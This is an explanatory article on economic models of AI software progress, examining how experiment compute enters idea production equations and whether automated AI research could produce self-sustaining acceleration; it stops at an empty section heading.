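# Where experiment compute enters equations for AI software progress

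## The idea production equation and the compute used in AI research

AI systems improve both because companies train them on more computing hardware and because researchers find ways to get more out of the hardware they already have. The gains from research are called software progress, and they include new model architectures, better training methods, better data and many small efficiency tweaks. To forecast software progress, economists use the idea production function, an equation from growth theory that relates the rate of new ideas to the number of researchers and the stock of ideas already found.

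AI forecasters became interested in the equation because AI systems now do part of the research on AI. If they come to do all of it, better software would provide more research labor, which would in turn improve the software. The equation gives a condition under which this loop speeds up rather than slows down. In its usual form, though, labor is the only input to research. AI researchers also need compute (the processing work of chips) to test their ideas, and a company that gains a thousand automated researchers for every human one doesn't gain any chips as a result. Modelers can include this experiment compute in the equation in three main ways: as an input that combines with researchers, as a factor that multiplies the value of existing ideas, or as a minimum that each experiment requires. The choice matters most when researchers are abundant and the supply of chips is fixed.

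### Jones's equation

The equation goes back to the economist Charles Jones. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, modified an earlier model by Paul Romer whose predictions did not fit the record of industrialized economies. Applied to AI software, it reads:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · L^λ

A is the idea stock, here the level of AI software. It is measured by algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen since the start. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, at predicting text. By its figures, that compute fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold. dA/dt is the amount by which A grows per unit of time. L is research labor, human or automated, measured in human-researcher equivalents.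 The constant θ sets the overall pace. The equation's behavior depends mostly on the two exponents.

The idea-stock exponent φ (phi) describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is above zero, each researcher finds more as knowledge accumulates, which *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) compares to standing on the shoulders of predecessors. If φ is below zero, each researcher finds less because the easiest ideas have already been found, which the paper compares to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish were caught first.

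The range between zero and one is easy to misread, because both descriptions seem to apply at once. Dividing the equation by A helps, since it gives the growth rate of software, meaning the proportional gain per year:

growth rate of A = θ · L^λ / A^(1−φ)

If φ = 0.5 and A rises fourfold while the research staff stays the same, the staff adds twice as much to A each year as before. But A is now four times as large, so its growth rate has halved. Whenever φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find in the sense that a fixed research effort yields a falling growth rate, even if each researcher adds more to A each year than before.

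The research-effort exponent λ (lambda) describes how the output of ideas changes when more people work at the same time. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. The actual increase is likely to be smaller, because two teams may unknowingly pursue the same idea and some steps can't start until others finish. Economists call this stepping on toes. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods for fitting Jones's equation to data, cites a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns of this kind. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises the flow of ideas by about 52 percent.

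Romer's model amounts to setting φ to exactly 1, so the growth rate depends only on the number of researchers. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, a short review of this family of models, points out that a growing population would then supply more and more researchers and economic growth would keep accelerating, which did not happen in the twentieth century. With φ below 1, the growth rate settles down. For it to stay constant, L^λ must grow at the same rate as A^(1−φ), so if the number of researchers grows at a rate n, ideas grow at λn/(1−φ), and exponential growth cannot last if the number of researchers stops growing.

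*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence for φ below 1. It compares research effort with research results across industries, products and firms. For example, maintaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so the proportional gain per researcher has fallen to less than an eighteenth of what it was. Growth has continued because more researchers were hired, and automation could matter so much because it would offer a way to increase research effort without hiring more people.

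### Three uses of compute

Suppose an AI company wants to know whether a new training method would make its language models cheaper to train. It trains two small models, one with the old method and one with the new, and compares their scores. Those two runs use experiment compute (E). An AI agent writes the code, launches the runs and interprets the results, and running the agent uses inference compute (K). If the method works, the company uses it to train its next released model, and that long training run uses training compute (T).

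A single chip could do all of these jobs in the same week, so the distinction is one of purpose. It matters because a shortage has a different effect in each case. Too little inference compute means fewer automated researchers, while too little experiment compute leaves the same number of researchers with less capacity to test their ideas. Too little training compute limits the capabilities of the finished models, whatever the researchers have discovered. Cunningham and colleagues make the same distinction in their model, where experiment and inference compute help produce algorithmic improvements, while training compute and A together determine what AI systems can do.

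Jones's equation has no term for experiment compute, E, which causes problems even without automation. Erdil and colleagues list this omission among the ways a statistical fit can go wrong, because an analyst who counts only researchers may miss that growing experiment compute also contributed to software progress. If a field's compute and headcount rose together, a fit that uses headcount alone will attribute to researchers gains that came partly from compute.

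The choice of data can also blur the distinction between L and E. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarizes the same research, describes two quite different measures of effort that were used for the same term in the equation. For computer vision, Epoch used the number of authors publishing relevant work, which is a rough count of L. For the chess engine Stockfish, it used the number of tests run on changes that developers had proposed. These tests are experiments, so the chess series is arguably closer to E.

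### When software supplies the researchers

Now let AI systems replace human researchers completely. The number of researchers then depends on how much inference compute is available and how efficiently the software uses it:

L = A · K / c

Here c is the compute that one automated researcher needs at the starting level of software, where A equals 1. If A doubles, the same chips run twice as many. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

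dA/dt = θ · (K/c)^λ · A^(φ+λ)

The idea stock now affects its own growth in two ways, through φ because old ideas affect the search for new ones, and through λ because better software means more researchers. Dividing by A again gives a growth rate proportional to A^(φ+λ−1). With hardware fixed, only A changes on the right-hand side. So if φ + λ is greater than 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates by itself. If the sum is exactly 1, A grows exponentially. If it is less than 1, the growth rate falls, but A keeps rising.

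Erdil and colleagues express the same condition using the ratio r = λ/β, the return to research effort. Their equation for the growth rate has an exponent β where the form above has 1 − φ, so r is λ/(1 − φ) in the notation used here. When φ is below 1, the conditions φ + λ > 1 and r > 1 are equivalent, because both mean that λ > 1 − φ. Epoch AI states that if research is fully automated and the stock of compute is fixed, growth is hyperbolic when r exceeds 1, so that A would reach infinity at a finite date.

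Under steady growth with human researchers, the ratio r is the percentage by which a permanent 1 percent increase in their number eventually raises the idea stock above the path it would otherwise have followed. Under automation, a 1 percent increase in the idea stock brings 1 percent more researchers, so if r is above 1, each percentage increase in the stock leads to a larger one.

In a more general version, Cunningham and colleagues add up the strength of every route by which a 1 percent rise in A affects the flow of new ideas. Acceleration sustains itself if the total exceeds 1. In the simple case above, the direct route contributes φ. The route through automated researchers contributes λ, because 1 percent more software efficiency gives 1 percent more researchers, who produce λ percent more ideas. The total can change over time and may exceed 1 only until some input becomes scarce, so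 an infinite A at a finite date is best read as a sign that the constant exponents have stopped applying.

The formula L = A · K / c is a fairly bold simplification. It assumes that AI can do every part of the research, including judging which ideas to try. It also uses one number, A, for both the efficiency of training a model and the efficiency of running one. Epoch AI acknowledges that its computer vision data measure training efficiency, which is not exactly what the model needs. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that the two efficiencies improve at similar rates for language models, which makes the mismatch somewhat less worrying. The formula is also biased in the other direction, because it counts only additional copies of the same automated researcher,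 while software progress also makes each researcher more capable.

### The immediate speed-up and what follows it

Forethought separates two questions that discussions of an "intelligence explosion" often conflate. The first is how large the immediate speed-up is, meaning how much faster software progress becomes at the moment automated researchers become abundant. The second is whether acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that progress keeps getting faster after that while hardware and human labor stay fixed.

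In Jones's equation, the immediate speed-up from a jump in the number of researchers equals the factor by which that number increases, raised to the power λ. The exponent φ doesn't affect this speed-up because A has not yet changed. Whether the acceleration then sustains itself depends on φ + λ, not on the size of the jump.

This example uses φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, and assumes that automation raises the number of researchers 1,000-fold and that A was tripling every year until then. It also uses γ = 0.5 for the weight of experiment compute against labor in research effort, which matters only in equations that include experiment compute. These are round numbers for illustration, not estimates, and the results below are calculated from them, not taken from a published forecast. The yearly tripling is realistic, though. It means a doubling about every seven and a half months, and Forethought cites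 an estimate of roughly eight months, with a range of five to fourteen, for the training efficiency of language models from 2012 to 2023.

Without automation, if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute both stay fixed, the idea stock A initially grows at a rate of tripling per year, but that rate falls as the inverse square root of A. A takes about 3.9 years to rise tenfold, by which point it is growing at only about 41 percent a year. If it had kept tripling every year, the same rise would have taken 2.1 years.

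With automated researchers and no experiment compute in the equation, research immediately speeds up by a factor of 1,000^0.6, or about 63. A would triple in under six days and rise tenfold in around 11. The exponent on A is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, and the return to research is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. Both are above 1, so the process passes either form of the test and growth accelerates. The acceleration is gentle at first, with the growth rate about 26 percent higher after the tenfold rise than just after the initial speed-up.

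A small change to the case suggests that automation can matter even below the threshold. If φ is lowered to 0.3, the exponent on A drops to 0.9, so growth now slows as A rises. The immediate speed-up is still 63-fold, and the first tenfold gain takes around 14 days instead of 11. The two cases differ much only over far larger gains. A millionfold rise in A takes about six weeks with an exponent of 1.1 and about five months with an exponent of 0.9. Both are far faster than the field's pace of one tenfold gain every two years.

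Growth can also accelerate without an immediate speed-up. This happens if φ stays at 0.5 and the automated researchers initially equal the humans they replace in number. Because the number of researchers then grows with the software, A rises tenfold in 1.9 years, compared with 3.9 years for a fixed human workforce.

A tenfold improvement in 11 days is hard to believe, and the reasons to doubt it are factors the equation leaves out. Forethought names two obstacles: training each new generation of AI could take months, and a fixed amount of compute limits how many experiments can run at once. In the illustrative case, a thousand times as many researchers share the experiment compute that the humans had, so each has a thousandth of what a human researcher had. Epoch AI warns that if progress depends on experiments, and software progress does little to reduce the compute those experiments need,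 the simple model overstates the case for runaway growth. Forethought is more hopeful that software progress will help, because algorithmic improvements have made experiments more efficient in the past.

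## Compute as a co-input with researchers

The most direct way to add experiment compute to Jones's equation is to treat it as economists treat factory machinery. If a factory hires more workers but buys no machines, its output rises, but usually by a smaller percentage than its workforce. In AI research, the machines are the chips that run experiments. Researchers and experiment compute together produce research effort, which replaces labor in the equation. The effect of a thousandfold increase in researchers then depends on how well labor can make up for scarce compute.

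### The Cobb-Douglas form

Economists often begin with the Cobb-Douglas function, which gives each input a fixed weight:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · (E^γ · L^(1−γ))^λ

The compute share γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. Research effort, the part in parentheses, rises by γ percent when experiment compute rises by one percent, and by 1 − γ percent when labor rises by one percent. Doubling both doubles research effort. The exponent λ applies to the combined effort, so parallel experiments can duplicate each other just as parallel researchers can.

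With γ = 0.5, a company that loses three quarters of its experiment compute can make up for it with four times as many researchers. The extra staff might choose experiments more carefully, test ideas on smaller models or stop unpromising runs early. The Cobb-Douglas form assumes that the same trade-off holds at any ratio of compute to researchers, so a company with a millionth of the compute could keep up if it had a million times as many researchers.

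Suppose automation multiplies the number of researchers by N while E stays fixed. Research effort rises by a factor of N^(1−γ), so the immediate speed-up is N^((1−γ)λ). The speed-up grows without limit as N rises, but slowly. In the illustrative case, a thousand times as many researchers speed up progress by 1,000^0.3, or about 7.9 times, compared with 63 times when the equation contained only labor. A 63-fold speed-up would now take a million times as many researchers.

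Replacing L with A · K / c, as before, shows what happens after the jump:

dA/dt = θ · E^(γλ) · (K/c)^((1−γ)λ) · A^(φ+(1−γ)λ)

Acceleration now sustains itself only if the exponent on A, φ + (1−γ)λ, exceeds 1. This is harder to satisfy than the labor-only condition, φ + λ > 1, because better software supplies more researchers but no more experiment compute. (It may reduce the compute each experiment needs, but this equation leaves that out.) The return to research effort, λ/(1−φ), must now exceed 1/(1−γ) instead of 1, so with γ = 0.5 it must exceed 2. In the illustrative case the return is 1.2, so any compute share γ above one sixth prevents self-sustaining acceleration.

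The exponent on A in that case is 0.8, so growth fades after the initial jump. A takes about 4 months to rise tenfold, compared with 11 days in the labor-only version, and its growth rate falls by 37 percent over those 4 months. After about four years, growth slows to the old pace of tripling every year. By then A has risen roughly 32,000-fold, compared with about 80-fold if it had grown at the old pace throughout.

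### Compute as the only input

If γ = 1, labor drops out of the equation. Adding any number of researchers leaves the pace of progress unchanged, and acceleration can sustain itself only if φ is above 1. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses this limiting case to forecast how the time horizon, a measure developed by the AI evaluation organization METR, would change if compute grew more slowly. The time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that AI agents complete with a given reliability, usually 50 percent. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while the compute that companies used for research and training also grew exponentially.

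In the model, the time horizon depends on the product of A and training compute, and only experiments increase A. When experiment compute grows at a steady rate, A's growth rate settles at λ/(1−φ) times that rate. If training and experiment compute also stay in fixed proportion, and the time horizon follows a power law, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute's growth rate halves the time horizon's. Using OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, the paper projects that AI agents will reach one-month tasks at 50 percent reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the past trend continued.

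Whitfill and colleagues leave labor out because compute is plausibly the main constraint on algorithmic progress and because the assumption keeps the link between compute and time horizon simple. They call the assumption contestable and acknowledge that it rules out self-sustaining acceleration, which they call a software-only singularity. They therefore expect the model to hold only until such a process begins, if one does. Their forecast is not evidence against self-sustaining acceleration, since the equation excludes it.

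In their appendix, they add labor back with a Cobb-Douglas function. If staff growth slows along with compute growth, which they consider plausible because both depend on the same investment, the original result still holds. If only compute growth slows, the result depends on the parameter values. For OpenAI, they use a labor weight of 0.67, a ratio λ/(1−φ) of 0.95 and staff growth of 1.6 times a year. With these values, halving compute growth cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50.

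That correction is small because the appendix covers only a modest change in the mix of inputs, but it would be large for automation. With the illustrative λ of 0.6 and a labor weight of 0.67, a thousandfold rise in researchers produces a 16-fold speed-up, whereas the compute-only equation gives none. Even so, the appendix's values would not sustain the acceleration, because the return of 0.95 times labor's weight of 0.67 is 0.64, and the Cobb-Douglas condition requires a product above 1.

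### Changing the ease of substitution

A more general function lets the ease of replacing one input with the other vary. Economists call it the constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, function:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F^λ, where F = [γ · E^ρ + (1−γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

F is research effort, and ρ (rho) equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. If researchers become 1 percent cheaper relative to compute, a cost-minimizing company raises its ratio of researchers to compute by σ percent. At σ = 0 the ratio doesn't change, because each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute. At σ = 1, where ρ is 0, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. Economists call the inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

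Measuring E and L relative to their levels just before automation makes E, L and F all start at 1. The weight γ then still gives the percentage gain in research effort from 1 percent more compute, but only at the start, because the gain changes as the mix of inputs changes.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this function into Jones's equation. They add automated researchers to human ones, so that L = H + A · K / c, where H is human labor, and hold everything except A fixed. They find that A grows explosively under these conditions:

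| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 |
| σ = 1 | φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 |
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

When σ is below 1, fixed compute limits research effort, however many researchers there are. Near that limit, growth can speed up only if the existing stock of ideas makes further proportional gains easier to find, which means φ is above 1. But then a fixed human staff would also eventually produce an explosion without automation, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. When σ is above 1, researchers can almost entirely replace experiments, and the condition for growth to speed up is the same as in the labor-only equation. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ fall on opposite sides of 1.

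These are long-run conditions, and a process that fails them can still accelerate for a while. The same equation shows for how long, though the paper doesn't derive this. At any moment, 1 percent more labor raises research effort by a percentage that economists call labor's share:

labor's share = (1−γ) · L^ρ / [γ · E^ρ + (1−γ) · L^ρ]

Growth accelerates as long as φ + λ × (labor's share) exceeds 1. In the Cobb-Douglas form, the share always equals 1 − γ. If σ is below 1, the share starts at 1 − γ and falls toward zero as researchers become abundant, so any acceleration eventually ends. If σ is above 1, the share rises toward 1, and growth that slows at first may accelerate later.

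### The speed ceiling

When ρ is below 0, the term L^ρ shrinks toward zero as L grows. With E still at its starting value of 1, research effort approaches γ^(1/ρ), and the speed-up approaches

γ^(λ/ρ)

The case of ρ = −1 and γ = 0.5 describes, for example, research in which each result takes a week of work by people and then a week of computation, with no overlap. Infinitely fast researchers would eliminate the first week but not the second, so results could arrive at most twice as fast. When ρ is closer to zero, extra labor can also shorten or replace some of the computation.

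Tom Davidson calculates ceilings of this kind for AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note he describes as rough. He sets γ to 0.5 and leaves out duplication between researchers (λ = 1). The table lists his ceilings, and its last two columns show the results of the same formula for the illustrative case with λ = 0.6.

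| ρ | σ | Ceiling with λ = 1 | Ceiling with λ = 0.6 | Speed-up from 1,000 times the researchers, λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | about 6 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 8 | 4.1 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 64 | 5.6 |
| 0 | 1 | none | none | 7.9 |

The ceiling is extremely sensitive to ρ when ρ is near zero. The speed-up from a thousandfold rise in researchers varies much less, because it stays far below the ceiling when the ceiling is 64 or 1,024. At ρ = −0.4, the same rise brings the speed-up to within a tenth of the ceiling.

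With ρ = −0.4, the illustrative case looks nothing like an explosion. The immediate speed-up is 2.6-fold and can never exceed 2.8-fold. A takes nearly 18 months to rise tenfold, only about seven months less than if it had kept tripling every year. Once A has risen about sevenfold, its growth rate is back to the old pace, and it keeps falling after that.

### The argument that compute stops the acceleration

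The value of −0.4 comes from a dispute over whether a software-only singularity could happen. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that this is unlikely. Epoch AI had earlier judged it about as likely as not if researcher effort is the only input to research. It now argues that the assumption of a single input is probably wrong. The argument runs as follows:

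1. Progress in AI software requires experiments as well as thought, and experiments need compute.
2. Labor and experiment compute are complements, so σ is below 1.
3. The supply of compute stays fixed while the number of automated researchers soars.
4. Ideas get harder to find, so φ is below 1.
5. Research effort therefore approaches a limit, and after that the growth of A slows down.

Few people dispute that experiments matter. Of the software fields Epoch AI examined, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each at roughly three to four times a year. Epoch AI regards this as a sign that experiments contribute to progress, but concedes that it can't show whether experiments and labor are complements. The scenario assumes a fixed supply of compute because the question is what software can achieve by itself. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate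 from AI research of whether the two inputs are complements, so it turned to a study of US manufacturing by Oberfield and Raval, which put the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital at 0.7. Davidson rounds the corresponding ρ, which is about −0.43, to −0.4.

Epoch AI adds that with an elasticity of 0.7, any software-only singularity would fizzle out before efficiency improved tenfold. It doesn't give the calculation, and Davidson writes that he isn't sure where the figure comes from. He reconstructs the argument from the speed ceiling, reasoning that progress can't explode if it can never exceed six times today's pace.

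Another reconstruction, based on labor's share, comes closer to the claim about efficiency. It assumes that γ is 0.5, σ is 0.7, and automated researchers initially equal the humans they replace in number, so that L grows in proportion to A. Acceleration then stops when A reaches (r − 1)^(7/3), where r is again the return λ/(1−φ). If r is 2 or less, acceleration never starts. If r is 3, it stops after A has risen fivefold. It lasts through a tenfold rise only if r is at least 3.7, so Epoch AI's claim holds for any return below that. A sudden thousandfold rise in researchers would make self-sustaining acceleration even less likely, because labor's share would immediately fall to about 5 percent and r would have to exceed 20.

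Growth eventually slows for any σ below 1, not just the manufacturing figure, as long as compute is fixed and φ is below 1. The value of σ determines how fast progress becomes and how far A rises before the slowdown. Epoch AI also mentions that specialized software libraries, laboratory equipment and AI coding tools have already automated parts of research without causing an explosion. This is only weak evidence about what happens when AI does all research tasks, because under partial automation the remaining human tasks are a bottleneck. Epoch AI describes its evidence as poor and does not rule out an elasticity of 1 or more in AI research.

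### Borrowing ρ from other industries

Davidson accepts the formula for the sake of argument but disputes the value of ρ used in it. He reports being told that economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15. Some of his objections apply to any such estimate. The effect of ρ is hard to separate from other influences on output, and the estimates typically come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies by only a factor of two or so. Automation could change that ratio by many factors of ten, a range in which nobody has tested the CES function. This is a good reason to be uncertain about ρ, but not to expect a higher or lower value. It also counts against the Cobb-Douglas form, which assumes there is no ceiling and is equally untested in that range.

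A more specific objection is that most estimates of ρ measure what happens within a year or so of a change in labor, and studies of longer periods find values closer to zero. Davidson explains this with an argument from a 2003 paper by Jones. If a factory doubles its workforce overnight, the workers get in each other's way at first, but managers eventually reorganize production to make use of them. An AI company that suddenly gained many automated researchers would also have to reorganize its research, and Davidson thinks that fast-thinking AI systems could do this in days or weeks. A skeptic can answer that new research methods must themselves be discovered. To learn whether tests on small models reliably predict the behavior of large ones, for example, a company has to train some large models, and fast thinking doesn't shorten those training runs.

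Davidson also notes that the borrowed estimates concern the effect of adding workers, while AI progress would supply smarter and faster ones. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, who guessed how much faster AI progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Their median answer was six times. This conflicts with ρ = −0.4, because at that value even infinitely many researchers would speed up progress by slightly less than six times, even with λ = 1. If the guess is roughly right, either ρ is closer to zero or skill has an effect that a simple count of labor misses. For instance, a talented researcher may learn more from each experiment, which is similar to having more compute. But the survey is a weak test of anything as exact as ρ, because it consists of eight guesses about a situation that none of the respondents had observed.

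His most important arguments are that abundant researchers could optimize every part of the software, generate better ideas, design more informative experiments and end failing ones early. He also expects manufacturing data to exaggerate the bottleneck in AI research, because a washing machine factory has no real equivalent to running a smaller experiment. After thinking through these possibilities and talking to AI researchers, he finds a maximum speed-up below 10x implausible and one below 30x somewhat implausible. With γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, these judgments correspond to values of ρ above about −0.3 and −0.2, and he settles on a range from −0.2 to 0.

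The calculation depends on λ, which Davidson leaves out. If researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work and λ is 0.6, a maximum speed-up of at least 10 requires ρ to be above about −0.18, so the same intuition about speed implies an even weaker bottleneck. But someone who believes in strong duplication would probably also expect a lower maximum, and Davidson acknowledges that a skeptic could accept one. The dispute is then about how much faster AI research could go with unlimited talent and today's chips, which nobody has measured.

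Davidson's last objection is that the CES function assumes a process is only as strong as its weakest link, while AI might improve by several separate routes. Researchers could extrapolate from small experiments, improve the tools and instructions around existing models, or use models to generate better training data. A shortage of compute would stop progress only if it held back every route. The literature survey in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* provides evidence against at least the first route, finding that the largest past algorithmic advances took a great deal of compute to develop and validate. The other routes may still be open, but a company that moves to them gives up some of its best historical sources of progress.

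Despite his objections, Davidson expects compute bottlenecks to matter a lot after several factors of ten, though little in the early stages of a software explosion. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone multiplies effective training compute, the product of A and T, by at least 100,000 within a year. He says he isn't sure whether he and Epoch AI disagree about the outcome. His claim about the early stages is slightly optimistic by his own formula, because with λ = 1, a thousandfold increase in labor speeds up progress about 32-fold at ρ = 0 but only 10-fold at ρ = −0.2.

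### Today's researchers with an abacus

The ceilings assume equal starting amounts of labor and compute, so that 1 percent more of either has the same effect on progress today. The forum version of Davidson's note, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, makes this assumption explicit, and a reader's comment below the post objects that the results depend heavily on it.

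The commenter imagines an AI company with today's staff whose only computing equipment is a person with an abacus. If the company took its own situation as the starting point and used ρ = −0.4, it would conclude that no amount of hardware could make its research more than about six times faster, which is absurd given what computers have done for AI. The CES function treats labor and compute alike, so the same reasoning must be suspect when it limits what labor can add. In the comment's reverse example, a company with all of today's chips and a single slow researcher would conclude that billions of brilliant colleagues could speed up its work only a few times.

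The best reply is that the abacus company would have chosen the wrong weights. Its staff would have almost nothing to run their ideas on, so one more researcher would add almost nothing, while one more computer would be extremely valuable. The ceiling on gains from extra compute is labor's current share raised to the power λ/ρ. If that share is 1 percent, the ceiling at ρ = −0.4 and λ = 1 is a factor of 100,000, which is no longer absurd. The thought experiment therefore doesn't rule out the formula, provided that someone measures the weights instead of assuming they are equal.

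Roughly equal weights are at least defensible for today's companies, which spend heavily on both inputs. In a forum discussion, Whitfill cites a report by The Information that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. If OpenAI was minimizing its costs, γ would be about 0.59. At ρ = −0.4, that would lower the ceiling in the illustrative case from 2.8 to 2.2.

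A historical version of the objection is harder to answer. The commenter estimates that compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight factors of ten in the 13 years since AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, while labor had grown by three or four. If the two inputs have equal shares today and ρ is −0.4, the CES function implies that labor's share in 2012 was between 1 and 2.5 percent. Extra researchers would have been almost useless then, which the commenter doubts. According to the commenter, the CES view also implies that compute's share of a sensible research budget fell from nearly all of it to half as chips became cheaper. That doesn't obviously fit with companies continuing to raise their spending on compute.

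Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers over those years, so companies would have bought more of it per researcher at almost any elasticity. The change in quantities alone is therefore weak evidence against a low σ, which is why Whitfill and Wu compare quantities with prices. But falling prices don't explain the budgets, because when σ is below 1, a cheaper input should take a smaller share of total spending. A stronger defense of a low σ is that useful experiments have grown along with the leading models, in which case the number of experiments a company can run has grown much less than its compute.

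A skeptic could also drop the symmetry between the inputs and assume that more compute always helps, while the gain from labor levels off at some multiple however much compute there is. This would fit the abacus example and still limit the effect of automation. But it also has the odd implication that if compute and staff keep growing in step, extra staff eventually contribute nothing.

The abacus example is also a problem for the Cobb-Douglas form, which implies that enough researchers could replace almost any amount of hardware. Davidson mentions the extreme version, in which unlimited AI researchers do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads, and grants that it isn't feasible in practice. Automated researchers run on chips, so they would use far more compute to do the arithmetic this way than a computer would use to run the experiment.

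## Compute as a multiplier on existing ideas

In the Cobb-Douglas and CES forms, compute is an input alongside researchers. It could instead determine how much researchers get out of the ideas they already have. For example, a technique for predicting a large model's performance from a series of small ones is of little use to a company that can't afford to train the small ones, but it yields more results when the company has more chips. In this version, compute multiplies the stock of ideas, so A·E replaces A in Jones's equation.

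AI forecasters already use a product of this kind, called effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it for training as the gain in compute efficiency times training compute, and *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses it as the core input to AI development. Other models apply the product to the chips that run automated researchers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets AI labor equal to compute times efficiency, which is L = A · K / c without the constant. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a more flexible version in which a 1 percent rise in the level of technology can raise each chip's research output by more or less than 1 percent. Applying the product to experiments is less common and raises a problem with signs.

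### One exponent for two effects

The simplest version replaces A with A·E and changes nothing else:

dA/dt = θ · (A·E)^φ · L^λ

This equation and the repaired version below were constructed for comparison with Cobb-Douglas and don't come from any published model. The numbers are calculated from the illustrative values used so far.

With φ = 0.5, doubling experiment compute raises the flow of new ideas by 41 percent, which is reasonable. With φ = 0, compute has no effect. With φ = −1, doubling compute halves the flow of ideas, which implies that a company could speed up its research by using less compute.

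Negative values of φ are plausible. Some estimates from economy-wide data put φ below zero, and in AI research the sign depends on how much duplication one assumes. Because the return to research r equals λ/(1−φ), φ is negative whenever λ exceeds r. The return of 0.95 that Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI implies that φ is about 0.37 if λ is 0.6, but about −0.05 if λ is 1. With φ at −0.05, doubling compute would slow research by nearly 4 percent.

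The problem is that φ combines the help that existing ideas give researchers with the growing difficulty of finding new ones. Extra compute lets researchers do more with the ideas they have but doesn't make new ones harder to find, so the penalty for that difficulty should depend only on the stock of ideas.

### Separating difficulty from usefulness

Giving each effect its own exponent solves the problem:

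dA/dt = θ · A^(−b) · (A·E)^δ · L^λ

The exponent b describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and δ (delta) describes how useful existing ideas are to researchers who have the compute to apply them. Neither is negative. Collecting the powers of A gives A^(δ−b), so φ = δ − b, while compute has the exponent δ. More compute therefore raises the flow of ideas even if φ is negative. For example, if δ is 0.5 and b is 1, φ is −0.5, but doubling compute raises the flow by 41 percent.

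When E stays fixed, E^δ is a constant that affects the pace equally before and after automation. Labor keeps its full exponent λ, so the results match those of the labor-only equation. In the illustrative case, progress again speeds up 63-fold, the acceleration sustains itself, and A rises tenfold in about 11 days.

Compute is still important. If δ is 1 and b is 0.5, so that φ = 0.5, a company that lost half its experiment compute would make progress half as fast and would need 3.2 times as many researchers to compensate. Twice as many would be enough in the Cobb-Douglas version of the illustrative case, so losing compute does more damage in the form with the more explosive forecast.

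### The same power law with different labels

The gap between a 63-fold speed-up here and a 7.9-fold speed-up under Cobb-Douglas looks like a disagreement about compute. It actually comes from setting λ to 0.6 in both equations, where it has different meanings. In the multiplier form, λ is the response to extra researchers alone. In Cobb-Douglas, it is the response to researchers and compute growing together, and the response to researchers alone is (1−γ)λ. Both equations are cases of one power law:

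dA/dt = θ · A^φ · E^e · L^l

| | Multiplier form | Cobb-Douglas form |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent on compute, e | δ | γλ |
| Exponent on researchers, l | λ | (1−γ)λ |
| Restriction | e is at least φ | e + l is at most 1 |

Suppose a company found that doubling its researchers while holding compute fixed sped up progress by 23 percent, which makes l equal to 0.3. Cobb-Douglas can fit this with λ = 0.6 and γ = 0.5, and the multiplier form can fit it with λ = 0.3. With φ = 0.5, both then produce the forecast given earlier for Cobb-Douglas. As long as E stays fixed, no record of A could show which form is right.

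The forms differ in the range of exponents they allow. In the multiplier form, δ equals φ + b and b is not negative, so compute's exponent can't be smaller than φ. If φ is 0.5, doubling compute raises the flow of ideas by at least 41 percent. In the Cobb-Douglas form, e and l add up to λ, which is at most 1 if parallel work doesn't become more productive as it expands, so a field that responds strongly to compute must respond weakly to researchers.

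These restrictions conflict whenever acceleration sustains itself, which requires φ + l to exceed 1. Under Cobb-Douglas, e + l is at most 1, so φ must be larger than e, which the multiplier form rules out. Anyone who expects self-sustaining acceleration therefore has a reason to care whether compute's exponent is above or below φ.

The equivalence holds only for power laws. A CES function with σ below 1 has a speed ceiling, which the multiplier form cannot reproduce with any choice of exponents.

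### When better software makes experiments cheaper

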